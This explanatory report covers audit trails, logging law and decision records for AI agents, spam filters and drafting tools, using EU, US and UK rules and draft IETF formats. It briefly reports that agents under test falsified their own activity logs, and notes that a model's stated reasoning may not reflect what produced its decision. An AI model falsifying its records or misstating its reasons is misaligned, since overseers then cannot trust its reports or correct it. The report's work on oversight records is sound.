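- **Purpose:** to answer suppliers whose payments are late because of the change of banks.
- **Permissions:** to read and answer emails about invoices, and nothing else.
- **Expiry date:** 28 February, after which the agent stops unless the owner renews it.

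The expiry date is the most important part of the proposal because it stops the agent and makes someone decide whether it's still needed. Otherwise, a review would depend on someone noticing an agent that appears to be working well. The proposal also requires the system watching the agent, never the agent itself, to write the record of the agent's actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that agents under test at OpenAI in July 2026 falsified their own activity logs.

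There is some evidence that unregistered agents are common, although vendors paid for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, run for an unnamed vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved. Only about one in five had a process for retiring agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the survey rough, and an organisation with a single forgotten agent would count towards the 82%. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders, in which 39% said their organisations had more than ten agents in use. Google Cloud sells agents, but the number seems plausible, and most managers could not list ten agents from memory.

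A register would be harder to run for temporary agents. Bengio and colleagues note that some systems create, copy and destroy agents for single tasks, too quickly to give each a lasting identity. People are unlikely to write a purpose for each agent that exists for only a few seconds. The operator could instead register the standing instruction that creates them, and record which instruction each agent came from.

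China plans a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificate, among other details. That would help someone check a product before buying it, but only the wholesaler's own register could show that a clerk's instruction should have ended in February.

A register also contains only what people enter in it. GitLab, whose software many programmers use to store and review code, is testing a dashboard that shows which agents ran, who used them and what they changed. Agents from other companies that run on a developer's own computer appear only after someone installs a connection to GitLab, and a developer using a forbidden tool has good reason not to install one. The operator may do better to check records where an agent can't avoid leaving a trace, such as the list of active accounts and the bills for model use, and ask about each entry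 that doesn't match the register.

### Who should do the logging

Bengio and colleagues divide the logging work among three parties. The agent's developer builds logs that record inputs, outputs, the tools the agent used, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. (Tests of models' self-reports suggest that the written reasoning may not match what produced the decision.) The developer also gives users a way to see what the agent did for them. The deployer, usually the operator, adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts.

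When several agents work together, the third party is whoever runs the *orchestration layer*, the software that hands out tasks to agents and passes results between them. That party has to keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

For the deleted complaint, this would require the software vendor to make the assistant capable of recording the prompt, and the operator to make sure that it did. This division is sensible because the vendor knows how the assistant works and the operator knows which emails matter. The model provider gets no separate logging duty, even though it may briefly hold the only copy of the text, so an operator shouldn't count on getting the prompt from the provider.

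The division works less well when agents meet outside a shared system. Suppose the supplier has an agent too, and the two agents agree by email to extend a deadline. Neither company runs an orchestration layer that covers both agents, so each can log only its own. The companies could agree in their contract to keep both sides' records and use a common reference number, but they would have to do so before any dispute arose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents that share rules agreed by several organisations, and agents on open networks where nobody is in charge. The further an agent moves from its own organisation's systems, the fewer controls that organisation can apply alone.

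### Turning traces into evidence

Several companies now sell software that converts engineering traces into material for auditors. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe one such tool, which their own company makes. Traccia collects OpenTelemetry data about prompts, tool calls and safety warnings, and links the steps of each task. It then computes a *hash* of the content, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text, and sorts the results into packages for particular articles of the EU's AI Act.

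This could save an operator a lot of work. An auditor who asks about the mail assistant would get an ordered account of each task instead of a million separate entries, and could check whether anyone had changed that account. Naik and colleagues also usefully distinguish observing a system from governing it, since recording that an agent broke a rule does not prevent the violation.

A tool like this can only use the records it receives. If sampling discarded the trace of the deleted complaint, the package won't contain it. It also won't contain records from the clerk's forgotten agent, unless someone connected that agent to the tool. Even a complete trace of a successful deletion wouldn't show that the manager didn't mean "junk" to include letters from suppliers.

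Another limit of hashes is that nobody can recover the original text from them, which matters if the operator stores them in place of the text to protect privacy. Someone who still has the complaint can compute its hash and confirm that the model received that text. But if the agent deleted the operator's only copy, the operator would need to ask the supplier for the email, and the two hashes would differ if the supplier's copy had even a single changed character, such as an extra space.

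## Which records the law requires and why operators avoid keeping them

No general law makes an organisation record what its software decides. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it covers only certain uses of AI, and its logging rules don't apply yet. Older laws on securities trading, public records and personal data already cover some of the same systems. Operators have some good reasons for keeping fewer records than a reviewer would like.

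### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which come in two groups. Annex I lists EU safety rules for products that may contain AI, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. An operator that buys its software is normally the deployer.

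| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the six-month minimum. The words "under its control" leave a gap when several companies hold parts of the record. A company that only supplies the language model inside a hiring tool is probably not the tool's provider, so these articles wouldn't require it to keep its copy of the prompt.

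The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for a wanted face. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

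A hiring filter has no such list. Its provider could argue that times, error codes and version numbers are enough, but a rejected applicant's lawyer would then have little more than a technical trace to work with. A regulator could reply that nobody can monitor a hiring filter without knowing whom it rejected. The regulator's reading seems better, but the article leaves the question open.

Article 12 does not prescribe a log format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for agents, states that the article requires logging to conform to recognised standards. That requirement was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the enacted article.

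These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the European Union published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies.

Many older systems will stay exempt even then. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If one company starts selling a CV filter in November 2027 and a rival starts a month later, after the deadline, the rival has logging duties from the first day, while the first company may have none for years. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the test applies to each type and model, so new customers of the older product would presumably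 be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

AI products change often, so many exemptions may not last long. Providers and regulators will probably argue about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design.

### When a filter or drafting tool becomes high-risk

The European Commission lists spam filters as an example of minimal or no risk AI, for which the Act introduces no rules. The Act would therefore not have required logs from the filter that probably deleted the Florida court order. This is reasonable for most of the mail a spam filter deletes, but not for the few important messages, such as court orders.

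The classification depends on a system's intended use, so similar software can be classified differently. The uses in this table are invented.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A filter deletes suspected spam from staff mailboxes | No | It is the Commission's own example |
| A mail agent rejects job applicants who lack a degree | Yes | Annex III includes filtering job applications |
| A social network removes hate speech | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list moderation of public posts |
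| A delivery company scans its couriers' messages and suspends some of them | Yes | Annex III includes monitoring workers' behaviour |
| A tool turns body-camera audio into a police report | Probably not | Annex III doesn't list drafting |
| The same tool rates how believable a witness is | Yes | Annex III includes assessing the reliability of evidence |

The social network still has duties under the Digital Services Act, and SB 524 would cover the police report if a California officer filed it.

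The mail agent is the most awkward case, because its maker may have sold it as a general office assistant. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A recruiter could bring those duties on their employer by typing a one-sentence instruction to the agent. Unless someone kept the instruction, nobody could later show that the purpose had changed.

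Article 6(3) also exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, for instance those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 call for a narrow reading of these exemptions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A provider that relies on an exemption must document why it applies and register the system, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The provider must also explain why the system doesn't *profile* people (evaluate them by automatically processing their personal data), because profiling rules out the exemption. A program that files applications under the right vacancy might therefore qualify, but one that ranks the applicants wouldn't.

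Some harmful systems fall outside the Act because they aren't AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts with a fixed formula that averaged annual income, so the Act probably wouldn't require a similar scheme in Europe to keep logs, even though Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits.

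### Rules that apply whatever the tool

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep their business communications for at least three years. The rule applies even when staff use tools the firm doesn't own. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it hadn't kept business messages that its staff exchanged by text, WhatsApp and personal email.

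In June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, applied the same principle to AI. It reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If an AI assistant emails a customer about an investment, the firm has to keep the email.

FINRA also requires firms to keep written customer complaints for four years. If a firm's spam filter silently discards a complaint, the firm may have lost a record it had to keep, although its lawyers could dispute whether it ever "received" the message. A prompt is harder to classify, because a broker who types a question into a chatbot isn't obviously communicating with anyone. These rules mostly cover what people and programs send each other, so a firm would have to keep an assistant's email to a customer but not necessarily the instruction or the model version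 behind it.

Public-records laws give people access to information that government bodies hold. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), California's Supreme Court ruled that officials' messages about public business can be public records even in a private account. The same reasoning seems to apply to chatbot prompts about public business. The UK's technology department took that view of prompts in March 2025, when it released the ChatGPT conversations of its minister, Peter Kyle, after a freedom-of-information request from New Scientist. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The department's decision doesn't bind other public bodies.

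Drafts get weaker protection, and California's rule on them gives agencies a reason not to keep them. An agency can withhold a preliminary draft if it doesn't keep such drafts in the ordinary course of business and the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. An agency that routinely saves its AI-written drafts therefore loses this exemption, while one that deletes them every night can use it for any draft that survives, and usually has nothing to release anyway.

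Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

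To give that kind of explanation, an operator needs to know what the system received and which version of the rules or model it applied. An employer can't work out whether two more years of experience would have changed the outcome for a rejected applicant if it has deleted the application and replaced the model. The right to an explanation therefore indirectly requires a decision record, but only for serious decisions about people, so a company whose complaint was lost in a spam filter couldn't use that right.

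Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a softer approach. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. These create no new requirements, because the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules to AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples cover tools bought from other companies or embedded in another system, as well as tools that a firm builds itself. They would therefore cover a mail assistant that came with a firm's office software.

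National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Others had deployed the tools first and tried to add governance later. Some had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. A firm can easily test assurances about records by choosing one action from last month and asking the vendor for everything it holds about that action.

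Lawyers have drawn practical advice from the FCA's expectations. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) tells firms to check their policies on AI recording and transcription tools. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* recommends proportionate records of governance decisions, test results and monitoring. Such records would show who approved an AI assistant and how well it did in tests, but the firm would also need a record of the assistant's action to show why it closed a particular customer's complaint.

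### The case for keeping less

The GDPR also requires operators to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. This principle, *data minimisation*, is a serious objection to complete logs. A full log of everything a mail assistant reads is a second copy of the mailbox. It includes messages from people who do not know that an AI system is involved, such as customers, job applicants and relatives of staff.

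The second copy can also leak, a risk that an operator avoids by never storing it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chats and secret access keys.

Storage cost is a weaker reason for not keeping records, at least for text. If an assistant handles 2,000 emails a day and each takes 10 kilobytes to record, a year of records takes about 7 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Video needs far more space. The larger expense often comes later, if a lawsuit forces the operator to pay lawyers to search and read the records.

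Lawsuits also give operators a less flattering reason to delete records. Axon's product manager said that saving drafts would create "disclosure headaches". Under US federal court rules, a party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses them, a judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to that party only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. An operator that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days therefore faces little risk over records deleted before anyone complained.

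That policy can still backfire. An operator that keeps no logs avoids creating embarrassing evidence, but it also has no logs to clear itself with, as the Florida law firm found. An operator that expects to be right most of the time should probably want records, though one that has never checked its filter's mistakes can't know whether it is right that often.

Audit trails can also intrude on staff privacy. Someone may ask a workplace chatbot about a medical condition, a pay dispute or how to report a manager, and a complete audit trail would keep the question for years. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee who was dismissed after his employer recorded his messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether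 the employer had warned him how closely it would monitor him. The ruling means that an operator should tell staff what it records and have a good reason for recording it, but it doesn't forbid workplace logs.

### The order to save deleted chats

These interests conflicted when The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after its user deleted it. The order required it to keep chats it had told users it would erase, although those users were not involved in the lawsuit.

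The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, so large organisations that had negotiated better terms kept their privacy. Ordinary users couldn't opt out. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October 2025 the court ended the duty to save new chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. The next month, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case. In January 2026 Stein upheld that order too.

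According to OpenAI, the 20 million chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. So the plaintiffs got chats that OpenAI had kept anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) concludes from the court's orders that a stored output is a record even if nobody has read it. An operator might therefore decide that it is safest to keep no logs. But the plaintiffs also had a legitimate need for evidence, and the users' chats were the best place to find it.

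### Keeping the event and deleting the text

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a compromise. Their main example is an insurer whose staff use an AI assistant to check what a policy covers. An officer asks about damage from a burst water heater, and the assistant wrongly answers that the policy covers it. If the customer later disputes the claim, the insurer needs to be able to reconstruct what happened without keeping every conversation forever.

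The insurer would keep the structure of every request whose output could become a record, including who made the request and why, which documents the assistant retrieved, which versions of the model and its instructions were in use, and what the system decided. It would keep this information for as long as the law requires, which is 180 days for system logs in India.

It would keep the text only if the output became a record, or if the system refused the request or sent it to a person for review. Otherwise it would keep only a hash. Any text it kept would expire sooner than the structure.

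An output becomes a record when someone stores it outside the conversation, sends it to a person or system that didn't request it, or relies on it, which includes writing it in a file or letting a tool act on it. The retention period starts at that moment, not when the model wrote the output.

The proposal also limits who can read the log. The officer sees only her own requests, engineers see only performance data, and auditors see everything. The system records each time someone reads an entry, so a manager who browsed an employee's questions would leave a record. That seems a fair answer to the worry about staff privacy.

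An invented mail assistant shows how the rules would work:

| What happens | Structure | Text of the output |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts a reply and the manager discards it | Kept | Deleted |
| The assistant sends a reply to a supplier | Kept | Kept for a time |
| The assistant asks the manager before deleting a message | Kept | Kept for a time |
| The assistant deletes a message on its own | Kept | Kept for a time |

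The last row has a weakness, because the output might be only "delete message 4471" and a reviewer would also need the message itself. Darapaneni and colleagues reason that the log needn't copy a passage the assistant retrieved, because the insurer's document store still holds it. That works for an insurance policy but not when the assistant's action destroys the source, so an operator that adopts the scheme for email should also save any text its system is about to delete.

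Reliance is also hard for software to detect. Suppose the officer reads the wrong answer on her screen and tells the customer over the phone that the damage is covered. She hasn't stored or sent anything, so the system treats the answer as a discarded draft and deletes it. A dispute over that call would be very close to the kind the scheme is supposed to resolve. The insurer could reduce the problem by keeping all answers for a few weeks before sorting them, though this would sacrifice some privacy.

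The book doesn't specify how long the "short clock" for text should be. The time people have to complain would be a sensible guide. If customers have six months to dispute a claim, an insurer that deletes the text after 30 days will usually no longer have it when a dispute starts.

### When only a hash remains

Sharif's log format goes further and stores hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs. If an agent using it deleted a supplier's complaint, the entry would show the time, the agent and its version, the name of the deletion tool, and the word "success". The format also hashes the details the agent passes to the tool, including the message's identifier, so the entry alone wouldn't show which message the agent had deleted.

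The mail server's log lists the messages that arrived that day, so a patient reviewer could compute the hash for each one and look for a match. This works only if the reviewer knows exactly how the agent wrote its request to the tool, including the order and punctuation. A match would identify the message, but the reviewer still couldn't read the complaint.

| Question | With the text | With only a hash |
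|---|---|---|
| Is this copy identical to what the agent received? | Yes, the reviewer can compare them | Yes, if someone supplies an exact copy |
| Was the message really junk? | The reviewer can read it | No answer |
| Did the agent follow the manager's instruction? | The reviewer can compare instruction and action | No answer without copies of both texts |
| Did the agent delete other complaints like this one? | The reviewer can search for them | No answer, since similar texts have unrelated hashes |

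Hashes also protect short texts less well than long ones. A computer can try every ten-digit phone number within minutes and see which one produces the stored hash, while a whole email is too long to guess. An operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The reviewer then needs the key too, and if the key is lost, nobody can check anything against the hashes.

Sharif's format can also store a hash of the agent's reasoning. If a person overrides the agent, the entry can give that person's reason in plain words. A reviewer could therefore read why someone stopped a deletion, but not why the agent went ahead with the others.

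The loss is greatest when the operator wants to find its own mistakes. Someone has to read the deleted messages to find the legitimate ones, so a store of hashes is no more useful for this than a count of deletions.

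## What the record of one automated action must contain

A record can include the full text of a message and still lack most of what a reviewer needs. Suppose a mail filter quarantines a supplier's complaint and records only the whole message, the time and the word "quarantined". A reviewer can see from the message that it isn't spam, but can't tell why the filter caught it, who chose the settings, or how the supplier could have objected.

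Brandes decides what else belongs in the record by considering what a reader needs to do with it. With only the record and the items it cites, the reader should be able to explain the decision, know the limits of what it means, repeat it or see why nobody can, and challenge it. The record must also be true, which nobody can confirm from the record alone.

### Ten questions

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and justifies each one by asking what a reader could not do with a record that answered only the other nine. The table applies the questions to the supplier's complaint.

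| Question | What can go wrong if the record doesn't answer it |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The supplier can't tell whether the filter took the message for spam, a virus or a forgery |
| Why wasn't the answer obvious? | A borderline guess looks as certain as a match with a known virus |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Nobody knows whether the filter read the attachment, which contained the actual complaint |
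| Who or what decided? | The supplier doesn't know whether a person ever saw the message |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Nobody can tell a wrong score from a badly chosen threshold |
| What was the result, where does it apply, and for how long? | The administrator looks for the message after the quarantine has deleted it |
| What does the result not establish? | A colleague takes "quarantined as spam" as proof that the supplier is a spammer, and blocks the whole company |
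| What must stay true for the result to hold? | The message stays in quarantine after the administrator adds the supplier to the list of trusted senders |
| Can anyone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | A reviewer tries a newer filter, gets a lower score and wrongly concludes that the record is false |
| Where can someone challenge the result, and on what grounds? | The supplier writes to the sales department, which has no access to the quarantine |

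The questions about limits are probably the easiest to overlook. In one of Brandes's invented cases, a marketing team asks to publish a photograph on a campaign website and in paid social media posts. The licence covers only the website, in three countries, for six months. If the record contains only "released", a colleague may well put the photograph in an advertisement. The record also needs a note that the release ends if the licence lapses or the person in the photograph withdraws consent. Otherwise people may keep relying on the release because nobody has formally revoked it.

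Brandes designed the list for decisions that take effect as soon as someone makes them. For example, a photograph counts as released once the right person releases it. But an agent can decide to delete an email and fail, because the mail server rejects the request or the connection drops. The record of an automated action therefore also needs evidence that the action took place.

Brandes also wants the operator to write the record when it makes the decision, because a reader can't tell a later account from an excuse. One of Brandes's automatic checks rejects records created more than 24 hours after the decision, unless the operator chooses a different limit.

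### Three records in one layout

The same layout can work for a filter, a moderation system and a drafting tool. In the invented records below, a filter quarantines the supplier's complaint, a platform removes a museum's photograph of a 1930s propaganda poster, and a shop refuses a customer a refund for a kettle.

| Field | Quarantined email | Removed post | Generated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Message 2093, copy kept | Post 88213, copy kept | Letter 506, copy kept |
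| Claim | The message is spam | The post promotes hatred | The kettle came back too late |
| Why it wasn't obvious | Known supplier, unfamiliar mail server | The rule allows educational use | The customer posted it on day 28 and it arrived on day 33 |
| Sources used | Message text, but not the attachment | Image, but not the caption | Order, posting and arrival dates, customer's email |
| Model and prompt version | Spam classifier 12, no prompt | Image classifier 7, no prompt | Language model of 3 May, refund prompt 9 |
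| Rule version | Mail policy 5 | Hate-speech rule 3.2 | Refund policy 4: returns "within 30 days" |
| Score and threshold | 7, with quarantine from 6 | 0.995, with removal above 0.99 | None |
| Action | Quarantine for 30 days | Removal in all countries | Refusal sent by email |
| Confirmed execution | Quarantine listed the message at 10:14 | Page no longer showed the post at 14:21 | Customer's mail server accepted the letter at 11:42 |
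| Person responsible | R. Osei, who set the threshold | L. Brandt, who owns the rule; nobody saw the post | J. Patel, who approved the letter |
| Not established | That the supplier is a spammer | That the post is illegal | That she has no claim if the kettle is faulty |
| Depends on | The supplier not being a trusted sender | Rule 3.2 staying in force | Both dates being correct |
| Repeatable? | Yes, with classifier 12 | Yes, with classifier 7 | The count of days, but not the exact wording |
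| Route of challenge | IT help desk, within 30 days | Appeal form, within six months | Refunds team, within 60 days; a second person decides |

The museum's record makes the mistake easy to find. Rule 3.2 allows educational use, but the classifier received only the image, without the caption that explained the poster. The score was above the threshold, so the system worked as configured. If the record had listed only the image and not mentioned the missing caption, the removal would have looked justified.

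In the kettle case, the policy doesn't specify whether the 30-day limit applies to the date the customer posts the item or the date it arrives. The decision used the arrival date, so that rule came from somewhere other than the policy. If prompt 9 contains the instruction "count the days until arrival", whoever wrote the prompt in effect made a new refund rule that customers have never seen. The operator therefore has to keep the text of every prompt version, because the version number alone doesn't show what the prompt contained.

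Some confirmations that an action was carried out are stronger than others. The quarantine's own list is good evidence that the message is there. A record that the customer's mail server accepted the shop's letter is weaker evidence that she received it, because her filter could still discard it, as the Florida law firm's filter probably did with the court order.

The system can fill in most of the record automatically. The classifier version, threshold, policy and procedure for challenging a decision are the same for thousands of messages, so the operator can store them once and have each record point to the version in force. The system can add the item, score and time for each message. The hardest field to automate is why the answer wasn't obvious, but a filter could at least note that the score was close to the threshold or that the sender had written before.

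### What software can check

An operator with thousands of records a day will want software to check them. The usual tool is a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the fields a record must have and the kind of value each can hold. Brandes, who had earlier written a schema for decision records, tested it on three complete, invented records and made 164 defective copies of them, each with one fault.

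| Fault | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required property is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions is blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field that only this type of decision needs is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

The schema's overall catch rate of 31% means very little, because Brandes chose how many copies to make of each kind of fault and designed three of the four kinds so that the schema would accept them. Brandes also wrote three extra checks, each targeting a kind of fault already planted, so it is unsurprising that they caught all the remaining faults.

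Brandes blanked everything the schema allowed, including all 19 fields that answer the ten questions. The resulting record was still valid under the schema, although it contained no claim, rule or route of challenge.

The extra checks reject blank answers but not useless ones. The schema came with five example records, on subjects as different as a disputed label and the admission of a piece of software. All five passed every check, although their sections on how to challenge the decision were identical, word for word. Software can flag such repetition by comparing many records, but a person has to judge whether the standard answer fits the case. Some repetition is fine, because every message a filter quarantines may have the same help desk.

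Brandes also wrote a deliberately false record. In the true version, human annotators had split two to one over whether a product should carry the label "medical device", and a model had sided with the minority. The false version showed unanimous agreement. It passed every check and gave a reader no reason for suspicion. Someone would need a separate log from the system where the annotators voted to discover the lie.

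### The EU format and 25 real statements

Brandes then applied the ten questions to someone else's format, the statements of reasons that online platforms file in the EU's public database. The format's 35 fields fully cover four of the questions: what material the platform relied on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover what the claim was and what the result doesn't establish. No field covers why the matter wasn't obvious, what the result depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

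EU law requires the notice sent to the user to explain the options for redress, so the museum should learn how to appeal even though the public copy has no field for challenges. A researcher who reads the database can't check whether the platform gave the museum that information.

Platforms could answer the missing questions in the free-text fields, but they rarely do. Of the 25 real statements that Brandes examined, only two had free text that addressed any of the four. In one, the platform described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which hints at doubt. In the other, the platform told a host to update its registration details to offer short stays again, so the host knew what would end the restriction. None of the 25 explained how to repeat or challenge the decision.

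A good explanation can be very short. In one statement, the reason given for removing a browser extension was that it requested two named permissions it didn't use. The developer can check that claim and fix the problem. In another statement, the platform admitted that it didn't know when the content had appeared and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the upload would work. Software that reads only the date field would treat that date as the date the content appeared.

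Only Brandes has checked the language model's grading of this small sample of 25 statements, 23 of which came from a single day. Brandes had expected most statements to explain fully how the rule applied, and most didn't, so the grading at least wasn't biased towards the expected answer.

Nobody has tested whether people catch more mistakes with a record that answers all ten questions than with an ordinary log. An operator could test this fairly cheaply by having two groups of staff review the same 20 old cases, some wrongly decided, with one group using the fuller records and the other using ordinary logs.

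### Draft formats for agents' records

Engineers have submitted several formats for agents' records to the IETF as *Internet-Drafts*. These are individual proposals, not standards, and they expire within six months unless someone renews them. Sharif's log format, revised in August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a broader design and expires on 11 March 2027. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for agents' conversations, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August.

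A working group could turn such drafts into a standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to form one. In June, the IETF's list of such requests, *BOF Requests*, still showed this one as proposed, although the IETF had already approved several others about agents.

The table compares the two main drafts with the fields in the invented records. Kühlewind and Birkholz give only sample records and treat the field names as placeholders, so their column could change a lot.

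| Field | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Only within a hash | The service and type of action, but not the particular item |
| Model version | Optional | Not in the samples |
| Prompt version | No separate field, though a hash of the agent's settings may cover it | Not in the samples |
| Rule version | Optional | Not in the samples, which show permissions instead |
| Score and threshold | Optional confidence and risk scores, no threshold | Not in the samples |
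| Sources used | Optional hash of the input | A link to the user's request |
| Confirmed execution | Required outcome | The record comes from where the action took effect, but the sample shows no result |
| Person responsible | A code or role for someone who overrides the agent | The user the agent acts for, and everyone who passed on authority |
| Route of challenge | None | None |

Both drafts are better at showing whether an agent had permission than whether it was right. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Linked records from all three agents would show where the request changed, which a single decision record probably couldn't. But the sample records have no field for why an agent chose business class.

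The sample records also show, probably by accident, how an auditor could use the times. An agent adds an event to a calendar at 10:00. At 10:02, in a record with the same tracking number, the user upgrades the agent's calendar access from read-only to read and write. If these were real records from one task, the auditor would want to know how the agent had changed the calendar two minutes before it had permission to.

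Sharif's August version requires each record to show whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The March version lacked this field, so an operator could present a log written afterwards as proof that a safety check had stopped something. For high-risk systems, the August version requires a record of the permission before the agent sends a message or changes anything outside itself, and a second record of the result should follow.

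This is an improvement, but a reader has to check both fields. In a record written before the action, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so a search for successful deletions could include emails that the mail server never deleted.

One of Sharif's examples gets the timing wrong. An agent checks a sanctions list before paying someone £500, and the example marks the record of that check as written before the check ran. But the record also gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which could only be measured after the check finished. A reviewer who found this in a real audit trail should suspect that the software wrote the record later, or added to it.

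Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, argues that an audit trail should show why an agent acted, but the paper's sample code stores little more than the time, the session, the name of the function and whether it was about to run. When a function fails, the code records the error but leaves the time and session at their default values, so a reviewer couldn't tell which task had failed. The code is only a short illustration, but developers do copy such examples.

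### A model's stated reason

Suppose the shop also keeps the model's explanation for the kettle letter: "I refused the refund because the item arrived on day 33." That explanation is also generated text, so it can be wrong even though it sounds right and fits the policy. Models in Rastogi's experiment, for example, wrongly named something as missing.

The operator can still keep the explanation if they label it as the model's output and store it apart from the rule and the sources. Brandes handles the disputed "medical device" label this way. The record lists the model's suggestion as evidence, next to the three human votes, and names the reviewer who decided and the policy they applied. A reader can see that the reviewer considered the model's suggestion but didn't follow it.

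A reviewer with the stored inputs can also test the explanation. In the kettle case, the reviewer would change only the arrival date, to day 29, and generate the letter several times. If the model now grants the refund, the date matters. If it still refuses, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the customer's angry email may have influenced the decision.

The shop could avoid most of this problem by having a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, count the days and apply the policy. The model can then write a polite letter around the result. The count is the actual reason for the refusal, and anyone can check it.

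### Running the system again

A language model's output is much harder to reproduce than the result of a fixed rule. This is partly because most systems choose each piece of text at random from the likely options, whereas a score of 7 is always above a threshold of 6.

Suppose a mail agent deletes a certain message in 10% of runs and archives it in the rest, and that it deleted the message in March. A reviewer who reruns the agent on that message once in October will probably see it archive the message, and may wrongly conclude that the record is false or that someone has fixed the fault.

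More runs give a more reliable answer. If the agent deletes the message 10% of the time, the chance of seeing no deletion in 50 runs is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. A reviewer who sees none should suspect that the original input, settings or model were different. If the agent deletes the message in five of the 50 runs, the March deletion is consistent with how this agent behaves, but the reviewer still won't know why it happened on that occasion.

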